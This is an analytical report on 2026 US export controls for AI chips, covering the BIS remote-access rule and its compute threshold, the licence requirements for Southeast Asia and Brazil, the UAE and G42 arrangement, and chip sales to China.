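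In November 2026 the United States blacklisted several entities affiliated with Megaspeed and a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. Blacklisting cuts a company off from advanced American chips. It is an administrative decision that does not require the government to prove an offence in court, so the allegations against Megaspeed remain unproven.

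Washington said three of the companies it blacklisted in the region were Malaysian, but Malaysia recognises only two of them as Malaysian. The Malaysian government promised to tell data-centre operators not to host or provide services to the blacklisted firms, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. The government also opened its own inquiry into illegal re-exports, with help from customs and other enforcement agencies (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). A minister said Malaysia had not approved the shipments.

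These inquiries mostly concern purchases and shipments. Customs officers know how to investigate a false declaration about servers or their illegal export. Renting the same servers to a Chinese customer, however, may have been legal. An inspector who visits a data centre can count its machines, but needs the operator's customer records to find out who is using them.

### The new end-use control

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. As an interim final rule, it binds companies at once, although they can send comments until 19 January 2027. In its announcement, BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this unusual wording as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue it.

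In the text, "Super Intelligence", or "SI", means artificial intelligence, because an executive order changed the official term. An "advanced SI semiconductor" is therefore an ordinary AI chip, and the name does not indicate how capable the models are.

The central provision is an end-use control. A supplier needs a licence for advanced chips, or servers containing them, if it knows that they are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to restricted companies. A company is restricted if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo. BIS decides applications case by case, and the usual licence exceptions do not apply.

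The control applies in every foreign country, including allies, and to data centres that American companies run abroad. It does not cover data centres inside the United States because, as National Law Review points out, installing a chip there is not an export. This is a large omission, since most of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States. The rule does not stop a Chinese company from renting chips in Virginia. American investigators can obtain records from an operator in Virginia much more easily than from a foreign one, but the rule does not require the Virginia operator to check its customers.

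### What 12 million TPP allows

BIS did not translate the threshold into hardware. The table gives estimates from National Law Review.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

A restricted company could therefore rent about 750 H100s without triggering the control. At 40% utilisation they perform:

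750 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.40 ≈ 3.0 × 10^17 FLOP per second

At that rate, a training run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 390 days and one of 10^26 FLOP takes 10.7 years. Training with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones allows up to twice as many operations on the same chips, which would cut these times to as little as about 195 days and 5.3 years.

Neither 10^26 FLOP run is practical. Epoch AI expects the longest sensible runs to last about nine months. In that time, 750 H100s would perform about 7 × 10^24 FLOP at 16-bit precision. Grok 4, the largest run on Epoch AI's list, used about seventy times as much compute. The threshold therefore keeps a single rental far below the scale of frontier training.

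WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low. The rescinded AI Diffusion Rule would have let each buyer import more than twice that amount every year under its allowance for small orders. In May 2025 BIS had advised exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, but 758 H100s need only about 1.1 megawatts at the power per chip that Colossus used in early 2025. Many ordinary commercial customers will exceed the limit while using far less computing power than a frontier model needs.

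There are two reasons for setting the limit so low. BIS wants to restrict running advanced models as well as training them, and running them takes fewer chips. A customer can also rent slightly less than the limit in several places at once. Ten rentals of 750 H100s each give 7,500 chips, which could do 10^26 FLOP in about 13 months if they worked together as well as a single cluster.

The rule counts "linked data centres" together. These are separate sites, connected physically or digitally, that share resources and workloads "as a unified whole". A cloud company therefore cannot stay under the threshold by spreading a Chinese customer's computing over ten of its own sites. According to WilmerHale, BIS also adds up the access of all restricted companies at a site, so two unrelated Chinese customers with 400 H100s each would together exceed the threshold.

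Ten rentals from ten unrelated cloud companies are harder to catch. If the customer connected them for one training run, they might count as linked, but each company would see only its own part. Such a run would also be slow, because chips in training constantly exchange data. But a developer can test ten versions of a small model in ten places, or answer users' questions from all of them, without connecting the sites. The threshold therefore limits a restricted company's largest training run more effectively than its total use of rented chips.

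### Knowing the customer's customers

A supplier is responsible only for what it knows, but "knowledge" in export law includes awareness that something is highly probable. To show that it lacks such knowledge, the supplier must obtain information about the data centre's know-your-customer checks and be able to give it to BIS. The checks must establish whether people or companies in a restricted country own or control any of the data centre's customers, directly or indirectly. BIS covered control as well as ownership so that companies could not avoid the rule by restructuring or spinning off a subsidiary.

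If a data centre cannot or will not provide this information, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, and the supplier must resolve the doubt before delivering the chips. This presumption is the strongest part of the design because missing information can stop the sale, which gives both the supplier and the data centre a reason to keep records. Under an ordinary knowledge test, a supplier is safer if it asks no questions.

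As Holland & Knight explain, the control also applies when a data centre's customer is not itself restricted but trains or helps to train models for a restricted company, or provides models to it.

Suppose a supplier sells 2,000 B300s to a data centre in France. The sale needs no licence on the basis of location. One of the data centre's customers is a Singaporean AI developer that rents 300 of the chips and licenses its finished model to a bank in Shanghai. On BIS's reading, the French data centre would be giving a restricted company indirect access above the threshold, because the 300 chips have a combined TPP of 16.2 million and the developer is providing a model to a Chinese company. The supplier would need a licence if it knew this, or if the data centre could not tell it who the customers were and what they did.

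A data centre probably cannot find this out. It knows from billing how many chips each customer rents, and it can ask who owns the customer, but it usually has no right to see the customer's own contracts. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing rental contracts may not give operators the information they need. A customer in Singapore may also consider its client list a commercial secret, particularly if the data centre has to pass it to a chip supplier, which may then pass it to the US government.

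The records still depend on honest answers. A Chinese company could rent through a front company whose registered owner is a Malaysian citizen, and someone checking in a hurry would find nothing wrong. The Super Micro defendants allegedly built a warehouse of dummy servers for an inspector, and a false ownership document would cost much less. A careful operator could look for other signs, such as who pays the bills and where the users log in from. The rule does not require anyone to measure how the chips are used.

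### Chips already installed

The control still applies after the chips are delivered. If a data centre starts providing more than 12 million TPP to restricted companies, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, even if the chips do not move. The owner or operator must then obtain the licence, even if it had no part in the original purchase. A supplier that delivers chips without a licence has to warn the recipient of this duty, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

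The rule gives data centres that were already providing "significant" computing power to restricted companies 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. An operator that continues without one may "face future export restrictions". This threat could matter more than a fine to a company that plans to keep buying American chips, but it has much less force against an operator that already has the chips it needs.

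The transition terms leave much unclear. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not define "significant" for existing services, although BIS presumably means the 12-million threshold. The rule also does not specify which prohibition the 90-day licences would exempt an operator from.

BIS made one exception, for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products, services or content to users. An example is the software that chooses the next video in a social media feed. Systems that generate new content do not qualify. The data centre may provide computing power to restricted companies only for this purpose, and the company relying on the exception must report the arrangement to BIS.

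BIS justifies the exception for recommender systems by reasoning that they do not pose the same threat to national security. That may be true of the software, but chips used to rank videos can train a language model at other times. Checking that a customer qualifies for the exception would require records of what the chips were computing, which the customer has good commercial reasons not to share. A report to BIS is useful mainly because lying in it increases a company's legal risk.

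### Five countries and the chip factories

Besides the end-use control, BIS introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their intended use, because it considers the risk of diversion in these countries unusually high. Officials will weigh the effect on US national security, how well the country enforces its own export controls and how closely it works with BIS, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The United Arab Emirates has separate terms.

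Buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report listing the parties and their ultimate parents, the final destination, the type and number of chips, their TPP and the date. Amazon can therefore bring chips to its data centre in Johor without this licence, whereas a Malaysian company there needs one. Amazon would still need a licence under the end-use control if it rented more than 12 million TPP to restricted companies.

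The exemption favours American cloud companies in some of the fastest-growing markets. It is a reasonable choice if BIS mainly wants customers it can investigate and punish. But nationality is a rough measure of reliability, and a local operator that keeps careful records has no automatic way to earn the same treatment. Such an operator could have applied for validated status under the abandoned Diffusion Rule.

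The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list. BIS says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or blacklisting of the foreign firms involved. Unlike most export controls, which punish the company that breaks them, this rule also gives the host government a reason to look for offenders.

The rule's changes for chip factories address another route to computing power, in which a Chinese company designs its own AI chip and has it made at a factory abroad. Most chip designers own no factory and send their designs to a manufacturer such as TSMC. A packaging company then assembles the finished product.

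A factory cannot always tell what a chip is for, so BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out checks for factories and packagers to follow. The checks start from the presumption that certain advanced chips are controlled data-centre chips. According to a later amendment by BIS (2026), the manufacturer could overcome this presumption if BIS had approved the designer, the designer met the criteria for "authorised" status, or an approved packaging company was involved.

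If a chip's designer is based in China, one of the five newly licensed countries or certain other countries, or has a parent company there, the November rule removes two of the ways to overcome the presumption. The designer itself generally has to be approved or authorised, so a manufacturer's statement about the finished chip is no longer enough. A manufacturer also needs a licence to deliver advanced data-centre chips to any destination if their designer is neither approved nor authorised.

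The rule affects some companies that have no connection to China. Holland & Knight point out that Israeli chip designers cannot become authorised, because Israel is not in an eligible group of countries. Those without BIS approval will face immediate disruption. The cost could be considerable, because Israel has a substantial chip-design industry. Nothing in BIS's explanation of the rule suggests that Israeli designers were a target.

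### Does BIS have the authority?

BIS acts under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives it power over exports, re-exports and transfers. The legal question is whether that power covers services a foreign company provides abroad to a foreign customer. WilmerHale thinks BIS appears to claim in the rule that it does, but finds it unclear whether BIS has the authority for every part of the rule.

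BIS's position is fairly strong for new shipments. It has long blocked exports intended for particular uses, as it did in 2022 for supercomputers in China. Requiring a licence for chips going to a data centre that will serve Chinese companies follows the same pattern, because BIS is still controlling the shipment.

The argument is weaker for chips already abroad. If a Malaysian operator starts renting servers it bought in 2024 to a Chinese customer, nobody ships or hands over anything, so BIS has to call the new use a transfer. A foreign operator could object that it is only selling the service that BIS declared outside the rules in 2009. The 90-day licences raise this problem most directly, since they apply to services that were already running when the rule appeared.

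Congress could settle the question by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control cloud access to AI chips and other technologies. The bill has not become law. BIS had advocated for it, according to WilmerHale, and critics can cite that support as evidence that BIS knew its powers were insufficient. An agency may want a clear statute simply to avoid lawsuits, but BIS's support still makes its claim to have had the power all along less convincing. If the outgoing Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

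### The claim that older rules already covered rental

BIS also said that much of this rental had been illegal for years. In its view, the October 2023 control on chips "for an entity" in China applied whenever a restricted company was the exclusive or main remote user of a data centre, with more than half of its total computing power. BIS wrote that the control "is not, and has never been" limited to shipments in which the Chinese company receives the chips itself.

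The older control and the new one catch different rentals, as these examples with a single Chinese customer show.

| H100s at the data centre | H100s rented to the Chinese company | Share | New control (over 12 million TPP) | Older control as BIS reads it (over 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6,000 | 60% | licence needed | licence needed |
| 10,000 | 4,000 | 40% | licence needed | no licence needed |
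| 1,000 | 600 | 60% | no licence needed | licence needed |
| 10,000 | 600 | 6% | no licence needed | no licence needed |

The wording gives BIS's reading some support. "For an entity" is broader than "to an entity", and if a Chinese company secretly pays for chips through a middleman in Malaysia, the middleman is surely buying them for that company. The 2009 opinion was about whether the cloud service is an export, not why the supplier had shipped the hardware, so both of BIS's statements could be correct.

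Few companies are likely to have understood the law that way. The 2023 text did not mention rental, and a 50% test appears to be new to the lawyers now advising on it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's assertions about past data-centre projects "significant but contestable". A court would probably ask whether a company could have known about the prohibition when it made the deal.

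BIS advises companies that broke the older control to disclose it themselves. A supplier that does so admits to a violation that may never have existed. But prosecutors have five years from each shipment to bring charges, so a supplier that stays silent about a deal from the end of 2023 is at risk until the end of 2028. BIS may have made the retroactive claim to gather information, since it would learn from each disclosure about a data centre that served Chinese customers. The claim may also make companies less willing to rely on BIS's guidance, because the next administration could reinterpret that too.

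### What it costs operators

Compliance work also falls on companies other than the chipmakers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises that anyone who owns, finances or supplies a foreign data centre may have to review its customers. A bank that lent money for a site because of a long rental contract with a Chinese customer now has to consider whether the operator will get a licence. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping the computing power for restricted companies separate from the rest.

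Large cloud companies have legal departments to handle compliance and can spread the cost over many customers. A small operator with 1,000 chips has to build the same system with far less revenue. Its simplest option is to turn away all Chinese customers, including those well below the threshold. That would make the rule stricter in practice than as written, though some officials in Washington may welcome it.

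Malaysia has the most to lose in Southeast Asia, according to CIMB, a Malaysian bank. In its worst case, data-centre operations are disrupted for six months and developers postpone a quarter of the capacity under construction, which would lower economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points. The loss would be modest for an economy that grew by 5.5% in the third quarter of 2026, but it would be concentrated in a few places and companies. Data centres and cloud projects made up more than a third of the investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026.

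### Malaysia, Singapore and China respond

Malaysia said it would comply. It planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington officially communicated its requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). Its second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, disputed the idea that Malaysian data centres mainly serve Chinese renters, saying that the largest operators were mostly Western and used the capacity themselves. If he is right, the exemption for American-owned buyers would free most of the capacity from the country licence, and the rule would affect a smaller group of local and Asian operators.

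Singapore offered to help with inspections. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on 17 November that his government does not enforce other countries' export controls but would act against firms that use Singapore to evade them. He also said that most chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country. In 2025, Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue from chip sales, but only 1% of the chips were in use there. An exporter's sales records can therefore be a very poor guide to where computing power is.

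Wong also said that Singapore knows exactly how the chips in its data centres are deployed. If so, Singapore already has the records that the new rule expects of operators. American officials could test his claim by checking a few sites against what they know about shipments.

Malaysia's government knows much less. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament on 1 December, "We do not even know who is importing these chips", and he asked the United States for a list of Nvidia's customers. Customs officers can hardly notice that a server has left the country if they have no record that it arrived. BIS will soon hold much of the missing information for new shipments, because licence applications and the monthly reports list the buyers and the number of chips. Sharing it would do the United States little harm, though a leak might warn a smuggler or expose a customer's plans.

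The rule's effect depends more on how Chinese companies respond than on the reaction of China's government, which had already denounced the chip-control bills in Congress. A company that loses its data centre in Johor can apply for a licence, rent smaller amounts from several providers, move its work to the United States or use Chinese chips. It can also hide behind a better-disguised front company. Chinese chips probably cannot yet replace the American ones, so many developers will try the other options first. Smuggling may also become more attractive, because a developer that can no longer rent chips legally has less to lose by buying them illegally.

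## The United Arab Emirates: access to chips in return for security guarantees

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has separate terms in the November 2026 rule because it had already made its own deal with Washington. Emirati officials began lobbying for advanced chips during the last two years of the Biden administration. They offered investment in the United States and security guarantees, and in 2026 the UAE joined the American war against Iran. In July 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) let the Emirati government and a short list of companies import advanced AI chips without a licence.

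Most of the guarantees come from G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is a brother of the UAE's president. He is also the national security adviser and chairs the sovereign wealth fund, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). G42 can therefore probably get the state's help with almost any security measure, but American officials can hardly count on the Emirati authorities to check the company independently.

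### From Microsoft's investment to the first chips

G42's ties to Chinese technology companies worried American officials. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company would phase out Chinese hardware. In April 2024 Microsoft bought a minority stake in G42 for $1.5 billion, accompanied by an intergovernmental assurance agreement. According to The National, Talal Al Kaissi, who runs G42's subsidiary Core42, says the agreement led to the design of a "regulated technology environment", a set of controls on G42's data centres.

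During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the United States and the UAE announced an AI partnership and a five-gigawatt campus of data centres. That is almost five times the power of New Carlisle, the largest data centre in the world in November 2026. Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt project within the campus, is under construction. The White House said that the UAE had committed to "stringent measures to prevent diversion", according to The Cipher Brief.

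The partnership was not binding. *National-Security Concerns Tie Up Trump’s U.A.E. Chips Deal*, a Wall Street Journal report from July 2025 reprinted by Hindustan Times, describes its broad terms. The UAE would receive hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips over several years. Most would go to American companies with data centres there, and about a fifth to G42. Some American officials were holding up the details because they feared China could gain access to the chips, and they discussed cutting G42 off from direct access.

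The Commerce Department approved the first exports to G42 in November 2025, together with exports to HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) gives the quantity as 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, enough for a 100-megawatt data centre in each country. It is unclear from this wording whether each company could receive 35,000 chips or the two had to share them. The first reading is more plausible because it implies about 2.9 kilowatts per chip, whereas an equal split would imply 5.7 kilowatts, nearly four times what Colossus used per chip in early 2025.

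If the 35,000 chips are B300s, their combined total processing performance (TPP) is 1.89 billion. The AI Diffusion Rule's standard allocation was 790 million TPP per country over three years. G42 had asked for 100,000 chips a year.

At 2.9 kilowatts per chip, a five-gigawatt campus would hold about 1.75 million chips. Measured by total processing performance (TPP), that equals about six million H100s, or roughly a third of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents that Stanford HAI counted worldwide. G42's controls would therefore have to work on a far larger scale than they have so far. The UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, announced the first Nvidia shipments in May 2026. Just Security found no published count of the chips in the batch that reached G42.

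### The favoured export group

BIS sorts countries into groups for export control. On 10 July 2026 it removed the UAE from two groups for countries that raise concerns about missiles or chemical and biological weapons, and added it to Country Group A:5, which also includes European countries, South Korea and India. The change mostly lets more buyers use exceptions to licence requirements that remain in force. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) corrects press coverage that described American technology as licence-free for the whole country.

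Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) explains that chips fall under a separate system, in which access depends on who the buyer is. The table follows the list in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026).

| Buyer in the UAE | Licence for advanced AI chips after 10 July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | not needed |
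| G42 and Core42 | not needed until 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | not needed |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company | needed, but BIS intends to review applications favourably |
| State-owned corporations, government contractors and other companies | needed, unless BIS adds them to the list |

All these buyers had needed a licence before. Unlike the Diffusion Rule and the licences of November 2025, the July rule sets no limit on how many chips an approved buyer may import. It also allows military use, since the Emirati armed forces are on the list. BIS describes the remaining risk as someone outside the list obtaining the technology.

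A company that wants to join the list asks BIS for an advisory opinion. The Commerce Secretary then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The procedure gives no formal role to the Defense and Energy departments, which employ many of the government's technical specialists and helped review applications under the Diffusion Rule. Thirty days is enough to read an applicant's security plan, but probably not to test it in a large data centre.

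BIS expected the whole reclassification to eliminate about 50 licence applications a year, saving 25 hours of work and $950. This estimate counts only the time spent filling in forms. Buyers save much more time than that, because a licence could take months. The government also loses the opportunity to ask questions and set conditions that each application gave it.

G42's approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. If G42 and Core42 have not become American companies by then, they must apply to stay on the list. The rule does not define what counts as an American company. According to *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* in Hindustan Times, which reprints The Wall Street Journal, Emirati officials have indicated that American investors would own most of G42.

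American ownership would make it easier for a US court to obtain G42's records, but it would give BIS little information about who uses the chips in Abu Dhabi. The deadline gives Washington some leverage, though the condition attached to it concerns ownership, not how well G42 has protected the chips.

### How the July and November rules fit together

In November 2026 BIS introduced a licence requirement for chips going to the UAE, four months after it had exempted the main buyers from one. The change mostly gave the July arrangement a firmer legal basis rather than reversing it.

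In July the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement for the strongest class of AI chips was still in the regulations, but BIS enforced it only for certain groups of countries, including the missile-concern group, which included the UAE. When the UAE left that group, enforcement would have ended for most buyers there, including companies BIS had never examined. BIS therefore announced that it would keep enforcing the requirement in the UAE, except for approved buyers.

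BIS wrote these terms into the regulation itself for the weaker class of controlled chips. Akin Gump's *BIS Upgrades the UAE from Country Group D to Country Group A* (2026) explains that, for the strongest class, BIS only described them in the introduction to the rule. Approved buyers of the most powerful chips were therefore still relying on a promise about enforcement.

When BIS repealed the Diffusion Rule, it ended the worldwide requirement. Without the new UAE requirement, unapproved buyers there could have imported the strongest chips freely unless another control applied. Holland & Knight describes an exception for transactions that involve only preapproved entities, presumably the buyers on the July list.

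The terms are stricter in one respect than those for Malaysia and the other four newly licensed countries, because American companies have no general exemption in the UAE and must be on the list.

The November rule also limited what approved buyers may do with their chips. BIS had stated in July that being on the list does not exempt a buyer from its end-use controls, which now include one on remote access. Suppose G42 has 35,000 B300s in one data centre and rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. The rented chips have a combined TPP of 54 million, well above the limit of 12 million, so G42 would now need a licence.

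Between July and November the same rental would probably have been legal, unless another control, such as one on military use, applied to the customer. Even as BIS reads it, the older control applied only if the Chinese company used more than half of the data centre, and 1,000 chips are about 3% of it. A renter probably would not have needed to be on the list either, because an end user in export law is normally someone who receives the goods.

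Export licences had limited how far Chinese companies could use Emirati data centres. Those limits disappeared when approved buyers no longer needed licences, a gap that Just Security warned about in July. The November control restored the protection for rentals above its threshold.

### What the UAE promised and who can check it

Al Kaissi says the regulated technology environment has a physical part, which addresses the risk of diversion, and a "logical" part, which covers access to the systems. In data-centre security, physical controls such as guarded halls and server inventories are the better defence against smuggling. Logical controls decide which accounts can use a machine and record what they do, and they matter more when a customer rents chips over a network.

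These descriptions come from the company that has to follow the rules. The table shows what is public about each promise and which terms remain unpublished.

| Promise or check | What is public | Unpublished terms |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of Chinese equipment | G42's chief executive announced it in 2023 | the deadline, the list of equipment and the results of any check |
| Physical and logical controls | Core42's general description | the security standard and the name of any outside tester |
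| Customer screening | suppliers' general duty since November 2026 to ask data centres about their customers | G42's own criteria and the customers it has refused |
| Reporting | a condition of the November 2025 licences | what G42 must report, to whom and how often |
| Inspection | BIS has export control staff in the UAE | whether they may enter without notice and what they may see |
| Penalties | BIS can change the list of approved buyers | what the assurance agreement provides for a breach |

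The assurance agreement is also unpublished. In August 2026 Representatives Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks asked the Commerce Department for the text of any agreement with the UAE on export controls or diversion (Kamlager-Dove's office, 2026). Meeks is the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, so the request suggests that even the lawmakers responsible for export controls had not seen the agreement. Nuclear cooperation agreements, by contrast, go to Congress before they take effect.

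Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published plan of guards, network defences and inspection dates would help a thief. But the governments could publish how often inspections take place, who carries them out and what happens after a breach without revealing those details. The Hexapartite negotiators, for example, agreed on inspection terms that outsiders can describe and criticise.

The July rule also lacks security conditions for chips, such as a cybersecurity standard or a right to inspect. The November 2025 licences had "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but Just Security argues that buyers no longer have to meet such conditions for new chips. Al Kaissi says it is inaccurate to suggest that G42 would now relax its security, and that the company will keep the controls it designed with advice from Microsoft and the US government.

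G42 has reasons to keep its security guarantees. Its approval ends in April 2027, Microsoft is a shareholder, and a proven diversion of chips would hurt the whole campus. These incentives are strongest while G42 is still waiting for most of its chips. A company that has already received several hundred thousand risks losing only future deliveries, so an American threat to withhold them is less effective.

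BIS says its staff in the UAE work closely with the local authorities to monitor trade. The staff can visit a site and ask to see servers, but the Super Micro case shows why they would also need to switch some on. It is unclear whether the assurance agreement gives them the access logs and customer records that could reveal a prohibited rental.

### The dispute over the upgrade

POLITICO reported in July 2026 that Commerce Department staff had warned of major security risks and that the White House went ahead anyway. Senator Elizabeth Warren cited this report in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). According to the letter, staff warned that the technology could reach China, and the administration overruled their recommendations.

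The warning deserves weight because export-control staff see licence applications and intelligence that outsiders do not. But their analysis is not public, and it matters whether they doubted G42's data centres, the UAE's ports or the wisdom of the precedent. Warren asked for the analysis and asked whether the Departments of State, Defense and Energy had taken part.

She also pointed out that the UAE belongs to none of the four international groups through which suppliers coordinate their export controls. Every other country in Country Group A:5 belongs to at least one. Membership commits a government to common control lists and gives other members a chance to complain, though it doesn't prove that the country enforces its rules well. BIS relies instead on the UAE's national system, which it calls a regional leader. In the same text, BIS says smuggling networks could exploit the UAE's trade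 links, which is the problem Warren meant when she called the country a hub for illicit shipments.

The most serious allegation about G42's past is that it provided China's Huawei with technology that extended the range of air-to-air missiles. US intelligence agencies learned of this in 2022, according to a Financial Times report, summarised by Middle East Eye, that relies on unnamed sources. If true, the allegation shows that G42 was a risky partner before 2024. It doesn't show whether the controls introduced with Microsoft's investment work, because they did not yet exist.

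The administration itself attributes the eased controls mainly to the war. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the UAE's position as a Major Defense Partner of the United States and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. The UAE had carried out dozens of airstrikes, intercepted hundreds of missiles and helped to keep oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz. Its officials approached the White House after the war began and pointed to India, which received better export terms after becoming a Major Defense Partner in 2016.

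This explains why the United States wanted to reward the UAE, but military loyalty is weak evidence that a country can keep its data centers secure. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, said that being a great partner on Iran didn't "necessarily mean they've demonstrated the capability to keep a data center secure".

Critics point to a business deal as another explanation. Four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Tahnoon and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that the Trump family had recently helped start. Trump later reported $263 million in income from the sale. Kamlager-Dove said at a House hearing that the deal looked like an illegal "pay-to-play scheme".

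The White House denies any conflict of interest and, as quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, says Trump's assets are in a trust managed by his children. That only partly answers the charge, because two of his sons co-founded World Liberty and Trump reported income from the deal. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, testified that he had not discussed chips for the UAE with the family or the company's executives. According to Kamlager-Dove and Meeks, Kessler did not say whether Lutnick had.

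None of this proves that the investment secured the upgrade. The stake was already 18 months old when BIS changed the rules, and the war fits the timing better, though both may have contributed. The agreement has the same problem either way, because neither an airstrike nor an investment is evidence that G42 keeps unauthorised users off its chips.

The UAE also promised to match its own build-out with investment in AI infrastructure in the United States, BIS said, according to The Jerusalem Post. Officials can check this fairly easily from contracts and construction. Before the first approvals in 2025, the Commerce Department pressed the UAE to fulfil its investment pledges, so this was one of the conditions that officials did examine.

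Otaiba presents the upgrade as the result of decades of cooperation and says the UAE is "all-in on American tech". Just Security says the UAE appears to have made no new security commitments and no visible concessions on its ties with China or Russia. The Commerce Department did cite an Emirati commitment to prevent diversion, which is consistent with Just Security's account if the department was relying on the promises of 2024 and 2025.

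### Data centres within missile range

Iranian drones and missiles struck data centres in Bahrain and the UAE early in the war. Amazon's servers in both countries went offline in early March 2026 and were still down in July, when missiles again hit its sites in Bahrain. Iran's Revolutionary Guards also threatened the Stargate UAE campus in a video. Satellite images suggest construction there continues.

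Measures against smuggling and espionage do little to protect chips from missiles. A strike can also make diversion harder to detect. If an operator reports that 5,000 chips burned, an inspector has to find their remains or accept the operator's count, and a dishonest operator could include in that count chips it had already sold. The IAEA faced a similar problem accounting for Iran's uranium after the 2025 bombing. Regular checks before an attack would at least limit how many chips could have gone missing earlier.

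The war also weakens the commercial case for building in the UAE. Before the war, developers there needed about 22 months to connect a 100-megawatt data centre, slightly less than the usual two years in the United States. Just Security assumes a six-month delay, a 10% increase in construction costs excluding computing equipment, and a yearly insurance premium of 0.5% of the capital invested. Under those assumptions, returns in the UAE would probably fall below American ones. Companies may then send fewer chips than the rules allow, which would lower the risk of diversion even if security did not improve.

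Skilled staff may also leave, and people who know how a data centre's access controls work are harder to replace than a damaged server. Only around 15% of the UAE's AI specialists studied in the country, compared with over half in Saudi Arabia, according to a workforce report cited by Just Security.

### Saudi Arabia and the wider programmes

HUMAIN received its November 2025 approval under security and reporting conditions similar to G42's. It had announced plans for 600,000 chips over three years, and some Blackwell chips arrived that December. According to Semafor, no other country in the Middle East, including Saudi Arabia and Israel, has received the UAE's export status. HUMAIN still needs a licence for new chips, so BIS can ask how it used the last delivery before approving the next. However, the detailed conditions are unpublished, and it is unclear how closely officials check.

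Saudi Arabia and Israel will probably ask for the same treatment as the UAE. Washington's most prominent stated reasons were military support and investment, so a government that wants the same treatment could reasonably conclude that these matter more than a record of inspections.

Under the American AI Exports Program, which Trump created by executive order in July 2025, groups of American companies propose packages of chips, cloud services, models and security measures for foreign buyers. The government can support the packages it selects with finance and diplomacy. The packages must comply with export controls, so any check on the buyer's conduct comes mainly from those controls. A buyer in a country to which chips can be exported without a licence could receive American support without first showing how it protects its chips.

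The State Department launched Pax Silica, a partnership on AI supply chains from minerals to data centres, in December 2025. A further declaration followed in November 2026. Pax Silica's projects include PaxPass, a cargo-checking scheme, and Foundry School, which focuses on skills. Cargo checks can help confirm that a shipment matches its paperwork and has reached the right place, but they cannot show who uses the chips a year later.

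Membership of Pax Silica does not itself give a country access to chips. The UAE and Singapore are both members. Singapore came under the new country licence requirement in November 2026, even though it had helped with the Megaspeed inspection. The UAE's government and main AI company kept their exemption.

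## Licensed chip sales to China, 2025–2026

The United States has also licensed chip sales to China, the main target of its controls. In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers and that the US government would take 25%. BIS issued a rule implementing the decision in January 2026 and had approved nearly 880,000 chips by May. Few had reached mainland China by November, largely because the Chinese government would not let them in.

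The H200 calculates as fast as the H100 but has more and faster memory. It is one generation older than Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the company is still not allowed to sell to China.

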